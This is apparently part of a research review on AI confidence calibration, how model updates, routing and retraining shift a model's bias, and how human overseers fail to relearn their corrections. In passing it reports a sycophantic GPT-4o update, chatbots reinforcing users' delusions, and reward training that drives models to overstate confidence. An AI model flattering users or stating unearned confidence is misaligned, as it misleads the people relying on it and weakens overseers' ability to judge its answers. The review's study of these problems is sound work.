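In the cases so far, an overseer who knew the task and how the model was asked could find a correction that helped. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a task on which this was barely possible. Six models received three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer, a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man, and state a confidence for each match.

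| Model | Stated confidence | Right matches | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.02 |

The first two columns come from sessions in which the models saw the answers without any background. The correlations also include sessions with three other introductions. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and its correlation was 0.12, so confidence accounted for under 2% of the variation in correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between confidence and correctness. The other three models were more confident when they were wrong.

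A discount rule could lower DeepSeek V4's average confidence from 88% to 23%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average needed almost no correction. But neither model's confidence would help an overseer decide which matches to reject. For GPT-4o or Grok 4.5, a rule with a negative slope would in principle help a little, though even GPT-4o's correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The negative correlations are also less certain than they look, because each session produced three matches that depended on one another, and Lee counted them separately.

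Lee's task covers only three texts, all on one topic and in one language. Lee also chose texts that contradict stereotypes: the teenager's answer is formal and hedged, and the oldest writer's is casual and about ice hockey. A model that relies on stereotypes will be wrong, and it will probably be more confident the more it relies on them, so a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy is close to what one would expect. Dai and Wang, whose models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on ordinary question sets. Lee's results therefore show that a model whose confidence is informative on one task can have almost uninformative confidence on another, but not that these models' confidence is useless in general.

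A model's internal activity can contain information about whether an answer is right that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the small models Cacioli tested usually stated 95% or more, but that simple classifiers reading their internal activity could separate right answers from wrong ones on the same questions, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A deployer with access to the model could use this information, but an overseer who sees only the stated figure can't.

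Lee's study also shows that a model's accuracy can fall sharply after a change that few people would think of as a new kind of task. When a phrase added to the prompt said that the texts came from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Its confidence varied little across all the introductions, so an overseer who had learned to raise its 67% confidence to 94% would probably have been about 25 points too optimistic.

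### What people carry from one task to the next

These findings suggest that overseers should keep a separate correction for each kind of task. The 240-person experiment by Biswas and colleagues also tested whether people keep even their general opinion of an AI separate for each task, using grammar, travel planning and questions about images.

Participants believed they were working with one AI throughout, but the researchers had scripted it to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of image questions. Participants did the tasks in random order and estimated the AI's accuracy before each task. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

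Participants carried part of their impression of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. For example, someone who finished the image questions thinking the AI was right 80% of the time would start travel planning with an estimate about 9 to 13 points higher than someone who finished grammar with an estimate of 50%. Once the researchers accounted for the participant's own estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

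People with a higher opinion of the AI let it answer more often. An estimate ten points higher raised the odds of handing it the next question by roughly 17% to 20%.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but this standard seems too strict. Someone who has never seen an AI plan a trip can reasonably take its grammar as weak evidence of its general quality. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how closely grammar and trip-planning ability are correlated in real systems. Participants also didn't treat the AI as equally good at everything. Compared with grammar, they adjusted their starting estimates upwards by about seven points for travel and nine for images. These adjustments were in the right direction but small next to the true differences of 30 and 60 points.

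Grammar was always the task with 30% accuracy and images the one with 90%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of accuracy. The result also concerns only baseline trust, because the AI never stated its confidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether people also transfer their sensitivity to confidence between tasks. It would be surprising if they didn't, since the learning model that fits Li and Steyvers's data uses the same b and w for every task the AI does. Under that model, a confident mistake on a legal question lowers trust in the next answer about code.

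### How finely a rule can be divided

An overseer who learns a separate correction for each category of task has fewer outcomes to base each one on, so chance distorts each correction more. A single correction based on all the outcomes is less affected by chance, but it is wrong for every category where the AI's over- or underconfidence differs from the average.

There is a point at which dividing starts to pay. Suppose an overseer has seen n outcomes for answers stated at 80%, spread evenly over k categories of task. Let v be the average of p × (1 − p) over the categories, where p is each category's share of right answers, and let s be the standard deviation of those shares. Separate estimates have an average squared error of k × v/n, and one shared estimate has an average squared error of v/n + s². Separate estimates are therefore better when:

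n > (k − 1) × v / s²

In the invented example, the two categories have accuracies of 90% and 50%, so v is 0.17 and s is 0.2. Dividing by category starts to help after only five outcomes. If the accuracies were 80% and 60%, it would take about 20 outcomes, and with 75% and 65%, about 83. Eight categories that typically differ from the average by five points would need about 560 outcomes, all at the same stated confidence, and few overseers will ever check that many.

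These numbers are for someone who keeps perfect records and already knows which categories matter. People usually have to discover the categories, and the evidence suggests they are not very good at it. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (unrelated to the 2025 experiment with the same main title), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which an AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and they could learn from feedback where the AI failed.

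Players did better when one combination of features, such as red and square, marked the AI's errors than when two did. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. One player, whose AI failed on all small circles, first learned to reject small red circles, then separately learned to reject small blue ones, and combined the two rules only after another mistake. Most of this player's errors came in about the first 45 rounds. In that version of the game, the AI's failures followed an exact rule, which is easier to learn than a category where the AI is right half the time.

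Some people don't notice that an AI makes more errors on one type of case than another, even when there are only two types. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) studied users of an AI assistant that judged whether blood vessels in videos were flowing or stalled. Two of its three versions made more errors on one type of vessel than on the other. Afterwards, 62% of the users thought errors were equally common on both types, and users' answers hardly depended on which version they had used.

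People may also group tasks wrongly when deciding which correction to apply. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people expect an AI to find hard what humans find hard. Anyone who expected this of the models on the law-school puzzles would have been wrong about four of them.

However, a counterintuitive error pattern may not bother people much if it is easy to see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ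 significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly users can see where the tool fails, and that the two patterns were about equally clear. They have not yet tested this by varying how clear the pattern is.

This suggests that most overseers should use at most two or three categories. They should be able to recognise each category before they know whether the answer is right, as with contract review and drafting emails, and the AI's accuracy should differ between categories by at least 20 percentage points. "Hard" and "easy" are poor labels unless the overseer has checked enough answers to know which tasks are hard for the AI. Written tallies would also help, because the overseer would not have to remember several sets of outcomes at once.

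## How updates change a model's bias and what users are told

A learned correction can also go out of date while the overseer's tasks stay the same, because deployers keep changing their systems. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026. When the version number changes, overseers at least know that their old habits may no longer fit. A silent update comes with no notice that users can act on. An update is still silent in this sense if its changelog entry says "improved reliability", because no one could use that to adjust a discount rule.

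### What can change besides the weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but a product's outputs also depend on everything the deployer puts around the model.

**The system prompt** contains standing instructions that the deployer places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Small edits to it seem to do little harm to calibration. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in this prompt, and the accuracy of nine open models on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 points between the best and worst dates of 2024. A user would notice less variation than that, since the range compares the two most extreme days of the year. For one small Llama model, the typical day-to-day variation in calibration error was 2.6% of its average, so an error of 10 points would mostly stay between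 9.7 and 10.3. Larger edits have a greater effect. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added a warning about overconfidence to the prompts of ten commercial models and cut their calibration error by between 1 and 7 points.

**The length of the model's reasoning** affects the cost of an answer and its calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's calibration error was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little reasoning and 0.015 with a lot. A user who knew that the deployer had shortened the reasoning couldn't have guessed which way to adjust.

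**Routing** sends different messages to different models behind one product name. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has a router that moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Lee concludes that for several current models, stated confidence mostly indicates which model someone asked. A router can hide which model that was. Suppose that answers stated at 90% confidence are right 85% of the time from a product's large model and 65% of the time from its small one. If the deployer raises the small model's share of these answers from a quarter to three-quarters to save money, their overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, although neither model has changed.

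Decision thresholds matter for systems that show a label instead of a percentage. If a triage tool marks a case "urgent" above 80% and the deployer lowers the cutoff to 70%, the label will also cover cases the tool is less sure about. A doctor who has learned how often "urgent" is right will now trust it too much.

**Serving** is the hardware and software that run the model. It adds little variation when it works as intended. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that batch size, numerical precision and chip type each affected calibration slightly less than the date did. Faults can do more damage, as Anthropic found in 2025.

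### Why training can move confidence without accuracy

When a deployer retrains a model, its confidence and accuracy do not necessarily change together. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes this to what different kinds of training reward.

Suppose a model can answer a question with A or B, and A is right for 60% of questions like it. Supervised training on example answers pushes the model to match how often each answer occurs, so it does best by giving A a probability of 60%. In training by reward, the model might instead earn one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected score is:

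0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. Xie and colleagues argue that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers has a similar effect, because it rewards the model for widening the gap between them.

Further training can also reverse the damage reward training does to calibration. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a calibration error of 0.163 after reward training. A further round of supervised training, partly on the model's own correct answers, cut this to 0.034. Users who had learned to discount the old version's confidence would then discount the new version's too much.

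Xie and colleagues measured the probabilities inside the model, while *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studied the confidence percentages a model states. In that paper, Damani, Puri and colleagues trained the same small model with two different rewards. One counted only correctness, and the other also subtracted the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With the subtraction, a model whose answer is 60% likely to be right receives 0.36 on average if it states 60% and only 0.24 if it states 95%. With the correctness-only reward, it receives 0.60 whatever it states, so nothing discourages it from overstating its confidence.

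| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The two trained models are almost equally accurate on the trained task, so tracking accuracy alone would not show that they need very different corrections. The first model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers on both sets of tasks, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that always stated 100% would produce the same figures. On the trained task, users should read the first model's 100% as 63%, while the other model's stated confidence needs almost no correction.

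The table also shows that one update moved the bias in opposite directions on trained and new tasks. With the correctness-only reward, calibration error fell on the trained task because accuracy caught up with confidence, which was already very high. On new tasks, accuracy stayed flat and calibration error rose by six points.

Researchers differ over whether reward training creates overconfidence or fails to remove it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's confidence rose during reward training, including its confidence in wrong answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds instead that the model already assigned high probability to nearly all its sampled answers before reward training, which left few cautious answers to reinforce. The two explanations could apply to different models.

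Reward training can also change which questions a model answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes models that attempted far more questions after this training. An overseer of such a model would see answers to harder questions that it used to decline, and the old correction would be too weak even if the model's confidence on the questions it already answered had stayed the same.

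Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Commercial developers can choose rewards that penalise overconfidence, and outsiders usually don't know whether they have. Given this mechanism, retraining is likely to shift a model's bias, but outsiders usually can't predict the direction for any particular product.

### Calibration from one version to the next

No published study seems to have measured one product's calibration before and after a silent update. The closest is Hsiao's September 2026 comparison of AI judges (language models that assess other models' output), which covers successive named versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

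In the main test, ten models read a source text and a claim, stated whether the text fully supported the claim, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model judged 2,700 claims under several prompts. The basic prompt explained what the confidence figures should mean. Hsiao's recipe added the warning to the model that it had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding.

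Hsiao used six measures:

- balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims
- the best balanced accuracy anyone could get by choosing the ideal cutoff on the confidence figure
- the gap between those two, which shows how much information in the confidence the model's own verdict left unused
- the accuracy lost when the model argued both sides instead of reasoning freely
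- calibration error
- spread, or how evenly the confidence figures covered the scale

| Model | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Change with the recipe | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | −1.1 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | −2.4 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | +0.6 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | +0.6 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
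| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | −1.2 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | +1.1 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | +1.2 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | −2.7 | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | −0.3 | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Hsiao emphasises accuracy, which the recipe lowered by an average of 1.8 points in the older group of models and raised by 0.7 in the newer group. Prompting advice that suits one generation can therefore fail on another. The paper calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in April and June 2025.

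For discount rules, the calibration columns matter more than accuracy. Under the basic prompt, accuracy was nearly the same across versions, but calibration error differed, and newer versions were not reliably better calibrated. The recipe, which works like a discount rule that the deployer writes into the prompt, removed about 60% of GPT-4.1's calibration error but less than 30% of GPT-5.4's. A team that had tuned its prompt on Sonnet 4.5 and then moved to Sonnet 4.6 would have kept its accuracy of about 82% while its calibration error more than doubled, from 3.3% to 8.1%.

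An overseer can't work out the new correction from these figures. Calibration error counts gaps in either direction, so an error of 9% could mean that a model is overconfident, underconfident or a mix of both. Differences of about a point may also be noise. When Hsiao repeated part of the test on fresh examples, the measured improvements changed by up to 1.6 points.

An update can even remove the signal an overseer had learned to correct. Hsiao notes that Google let developers see the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned to its words, but stopped providing them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards.

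### Graders that changed their standards

Two other studies measured verdicts instead of confidence, and they show more plainly how an update can make a learned correction wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 graded 101 points below the human reference, Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points below, and Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points below. A teacher who had learned to add 101 points to Sonnet 4's grades would have ended up, on average, 45 points too high with Sonnet 4.5 and 88 points too low with Sonnet 4.6.

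All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the grades by more than chance would explain. Two made the model more lenient and three made it stricter, by 19 to 133 points. A user who knew only that an update had happened would have had no basis for guessing the direction.

Guo asked twenty models to review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of papers as worth accepting. The next four versions accepted 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, while 31% of human reviews favored acceptance. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points from the first version to the last.

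The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another batch. Most of the change therefore seems to have been in each version's threshold for acceptance, which is closer to a shift in the intercept of a discount rule than in its slope. Guo also tried to correct the threshold by telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%, so stating the target widened the gap. Guo concludes that anyone who uses a cutoff on such scores has to check it against human decisions for each version.

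### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

All of those versions had different names, so a careful user could have known to learn a new correction. In some documented cases, however, the name stayed the same after an update.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rollback to users' frustration with the model's sycophancy, or excessive agreement with them. Nobody appears to have published how the update affected the model's calibration. Lu and Yin found that people who don't find out whether an AI was right tend to trust it more when it agrees with them, so the update could still have misled overseers.

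In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. It did not report a measured shift in Claude's confidence. Because the faults were intermittent, two users of the same model could have had quite different experiences. A user who learned to discount Claude's confidence more heavily in those weeks would have needed to unlearn that after the repair.

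Kirgis and colleagues documented a larger change. They tested how chatbots respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their own results from October 2025 with an earlier run from August. Both runs used the same model name to access ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's developer API. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two runs, so a difference in test procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The model name ended in "latest", and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can switch such a name to a new version at any time.

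Dated model names are supposed to refer to versions that don't change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible exception. The researchers tested how strongly a dated version of GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, shaped the preferences of an AI agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026 they found a strong effect in eight runs, but in June the same test gave exactly zero in all eight. They checked that the procedure and model name were identical and inferred an unannounced update. The zeros could also have occurred because the format of the answers changed and the researchers' software failed to read them, so this case is suggestive at best.

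A model's answers can vary even when it hasn't been updated, which complicates comparisons over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, but they also found that a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question. Getting a different answer today than last week is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

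### Update opacity and disclosure above a threshold

Even users who know about an update may not understand what it changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley named this problem update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain why its output differs from an earlier version's for the same input.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea from the model to the whole system and describes three ways this opacity arises. The deployer may never have recorded what changed, the information may sit in documents that users can't reach in time, or users may have it but find it too technical to act on. In the paper's main example, an emergency doctor has learned from months of use when to rely on a stroke-triage system. The provider then retrains it after a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system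 starts to recommend transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, so what the doctor learned no longer matches how the system behaves.

Announcing every update would bury users in notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. At deployment, the provider records a set of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. After each update it repeats them and calculates the distance from the original values, for example by adding up the absolute differences. The rule is:

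disclose the update if distance(measurements at deployment, measurements now) > threshold

The threshold is well within the range in which the system still meets its legal requirements, so users are told about changes too small to trigger a new assessment. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner naming the affected patients and could click it for a summary of which recommendations changed and in which direction. Auditors would get a full record.

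The proposal suits discount rules in principle, because a provider could include calibration among the measurements. But it compares every update with the originally deployed system, whereas users have adapted to a more recent version. Suppose the system starts with no overconfidence, and the provider must notify users when an update differs from that starting point by more than 5 points. One update makes the system 4 points overconfident, and the next makes it 4 points underconfident. Neither triggers a notice, yet users who had adjusted to the first update face a change of 8 points. The provider could catch this by comparing each update with every version since the last notice.

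The rule also depends on what the provider measures. In the stroke example the overall figures improved, so the provider would have had to issue a notice only if it measured results for separate groups of patients or how often each recommendation appears. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single choice of measurements or threshold is correct and that providers have to justify theirs case by case. They illustrate the rule with a hypothetical system and haven't tested whether such notices help people readjust. Experiments on users after an update provide more direct evidence on that question.

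### What the law requires

European law focuses on whether an updated system still complies rather than whether users' habits still suit it. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, those whose purpose affects people's safety or rights. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, these providers must supply instructions for use (Article 13), design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), keep technical documentation, and monitor performance after release (Article 72).

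If an update counts as a "substantial modification", the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale.

| Change to a high-risk system | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed | Yes |
| The provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it affects compliance | Yes |
| The provider planned and documented it in the first assessment, as with scheduled retraining | No |

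Under the last row, a planned recalibration that corrected a system's overconfidence would need no new assessment, even though users who kept their old discount would then be correcting for a bias that had already been removed. Updated instructions could warn users who read them, but Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act doesn't specify in enough detail how providers should explain permitted changes to different users.

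These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Even then, the duties won't cover many everyday uses of chat assistants and coding agents, which fall outside the high-risk category.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will keep the product safe and effective. It can then make those changes without seeking authorisation each time, while monitoring real-world performance. Such a plan makes updates predictable for the regulator, but a doctor benefits only if the manufacturer also explains how an update changed the outputs.

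### What a fixed version offers

A fixed (also called pinned or dated) version lets a customer keep using the same model after the provider releases a newer one. This mainly helps developers and companies that use a model through an API. A hospital that builds its own tool on a fixed version can choose when to switch, test the new version first and tell its staff. People who use a chat app get whatever the deployer runs that day. They may be able to choose a model from a menu, but the deployer can still change the prompt, the routing and the software around it.

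Accuracy can vary even when API customers use a fixed version of a model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a dated version of GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt, but OpenAI's servers still inserted the current date, and accuracy varied by up to 4 points over a week. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI provides that API version so that developers can evaluate the app's behaviour. A company that measures calibration through an API may therefore get figures that don't apply to employees who use the app.

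Regular checks can reveal changes to a model whose name stays the same. Sunkavalli tested a simple check in which a user keeps a set of essays, has the model grade them again from time to time, and compares the new grades with the old ones. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change required about 100. The check needs so few essays because it compares the model's grades on the same essays.

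The same method would work for stated confidence. If a model's confidence in individual answers typically moves up or down by 10 points between versions, a user could detect an average shift of about 4.5 points with 20 repeated questions, using the two-standard-error test from earlier sections. Detecting a 10-point bias from new outcomes takes about 84 outcomes. But to find out whether accuracy changed along with confidence, the user also has to mark the answers, and 20 marked answers are too few to detect anything but a very large change.

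Providers eventually withdraw old versions, sometimes at short notice. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. A customer who stays on one version until it is withdrawn avoids the smaller changes in between but gets their combined effect all at once. A conference that had set its cutoff with Opus 4.6 and moved straight to Opus 5.5 would have gone from accepting 82% of Guo's main sample to accepting 12%.

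## What happens to people's judgement after an update

An overseer who has learned the right correction for one version of an AI will probably keep applying it to the next version until enough outcomes contradict it. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned over 50 trials to correct an overconfident or underconfident AI. The experiment provides enough detail to estimate the harm this delay could do, but the estimate is only illustrative because none of the AIs changed its bias partway through.

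### The cost of an outdated rule

Li and Steyvers drew each AI's confidence figures from two bell curves in log-odds, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Every curve had a standard deviation of 0.5, and half the answers were right.

| AI | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) |
| No built-in bias | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) |
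| Underconfident | 0 (50%) | −2 (12%) |

As calculated earlier, the average participant's final cutoff was a log-odds of about 0.68 (a stated 66%) with the overconfident AI and −0.89 (29%) with the underconfident one. Suppose an overseer accepts everything above their cutoff, rejects everything below it, and keeps the same cutoff after the AI is updated.

1. The overconfident AI loses its bias. Its right answers now average 1, and the cutoff of 0.68 is 0.64 standard deviations below that. About 26% of a bell curve lies below this point, so the overseer rejects about 26% of right answers.
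2. The overconfident AI becomes underconfident. Its right answers now average 0, and the cutoff is 1.36 standard deviations above that. The overseer rejects about 91% of right answers.
3. The underconfident AI becomes overconfident. Its wrong answers now average 0, and the cutoff of −0.89 is 1.79 standard deviations below that. The overseer accepts about 96% of wrong answers.

People don't apply sharp cutoffs, though. In a more realistic version, the overseer accepts each answer with the probability that the learned rule gives it. This version predicts that participants would accept about 95% of the overconfident AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They accepted 92% and 19% in the last ten trials, so the version describes their behaviour well.

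| Change in the AI | Mistake that results | Sharp cutoff | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident to no bias | Right answers rejected | 26% | 34% |
| Overconfident to underconfident | Right answers rejected | 91% | 80% |
| Underconfident to no bias | Wrong answers accepted | 42% | 45% |
| Underconfident to overconfident | Wrong answers accepted | 96% | 87% |

Complete reversals of bias are probably rare, so the first row, where an update removes the AI's overconfidence, is more realistic. Overseers who kept marking down the AI's confidence by the old amount would reject between a quarter and a third of the right answers. The AI's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as clearly as before, and someone who used the best cutoff could still judge 97% of answers correctly.

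Under the graded rule, when an AI changes from overconfident to underconfident, an overseer's share of correct judgements falls from about 88% to 60%. An overseer who saw every outcome could detect a drop that large after about a dozen outcomes, using the two-standard-error test described earlier. We don't know whether people would actually notice it, because no published experiment seems to have trained people on one confidence bias and then changed it without telling them. The closest studies changed the model, its explanations, where its errors occur or, for a few answers, its confidence.

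### Whether people notice

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that the model behind a tool has changed. They asked 252 participants to identify the people in American Civil War portraits using face-recognition software, which listed possible matches with a similarity score for each. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, chosen at random. After every search except the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

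People correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons. They were right 57.0% of the time when it had changed and 38.4% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues interpret this as people being better at noticing change than continuity, but a general tendency to answer "different" is a simpler explanation. People gave that answer in 57% of the comparisons with a change and about 62% of those without one, so their answers did not help to tell whether the model had changed.

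The older model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the newer one returned 20. Participants could see both counts side by side when they compared the models, but the gap didn't predict their answers. They relied on how accurate each set of results seemed, which also depends on the photo. Participants saw seven photos over the eight searches, so they were nearly always comparing results for two different faces, and a hard photo after an easy one could make the model seem worse. Overseers face the same problem when their tasks vary from day to day.

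Participants responded differently to the newer model even though they didn't recognise it. They rated it more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), spent about 17 seconds less on each search, and had 46% higher odds of calling a candidate a match. Believing that the model had switched had almost no effect, except that people scrolled through about two more results.

The newer model helped people only modestly. They picked out 63% of the correct matches on their screens, compared with 56% with the older model, and were no less likely to accept a wrong face. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out much of what the newer model contributed. It counts only the matches that the software had already put on the screen, and the newer model found 76% of the available matches while the older one found 54%.

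The experiment also gave people little chance to form habits, because the model could change at any search. Someone who had used one model for a year might do better. Mohanty and colleagues' second study included ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying portraits, who had long used the older model. The website told them a new model was available, without describing it, and let them switch between the two. Over two weeks they preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19.

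These users knew the model had changed but disagreed about how. One thought the new model matched eyes and ears better, while another trusted the old one to consider a wider range of features. One believed the new model could read words tagged on the photos. Some felt the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Ten people are too few to show how common such theories are, but their diaries show that experienced users can draw contradictory conclusions from the label "new model".

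Users of chat assistants have even less to compare. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily questions to Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. On six days the model usually gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Users could have discovered this instance of update opacity only by asking the model about itself. The model's confidence in its scores for presidential actions did not differ significantly between those six days and the others, so a learned discount might still have worked after this change.

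People seem to become more open to relearning when they know they are using a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The users' phrasing had largely settled by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, but after the switch it varied about as much as a typical beginner's. These users chose to try the newer model, so they were probably keener to experiment than people whose employer switches models for them. How people phrase requests is also only indirect evidence of how they judge the answers.

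### Noticing a change without knowing what to do about it

An announced update can change people's opinion of an AI without changing how they use it. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. For each case, an AI made a prediction and highlighted the two facts that had influenced it most. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. In the next 15, the highlighted facts changed for some participants but not others, while everyone saw the same predictions. Participants never learned which predictions were right.

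Participants generally noticed when the explanations changed, especially if they had understood how the old model worked. But the changes had no reliable effect on how often their final answers matched the AI's in the mushroom experiment (361 people) or the two loan experiments (394 and 412 people).

In the loan experiments, people tended to say they trusted the AI more when the new explanations cited facts that people consider relevant, such as income and credit score, and less when the explanations cited apparently irrelevant facts, such as the month of the loan. The AI was right on 12 of the last 15 mushrooms whichever explanation people saw, so a deployer that relied on trust surveys after an update could measure a change in trust unrelated to accuracy.

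Among participants who had understood the old model well, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people have learned from product advertising to expect every new version to be better.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) found a similar bias when people trained an agent in a simple computer game. The agent earned points for collecting some coloured balls and lost points for stepping in lava. Over five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then offered them the version that best matched their corrections. Participants tended to assume their feedback had helped, although the researchers had warned them updates could make the agent worse.

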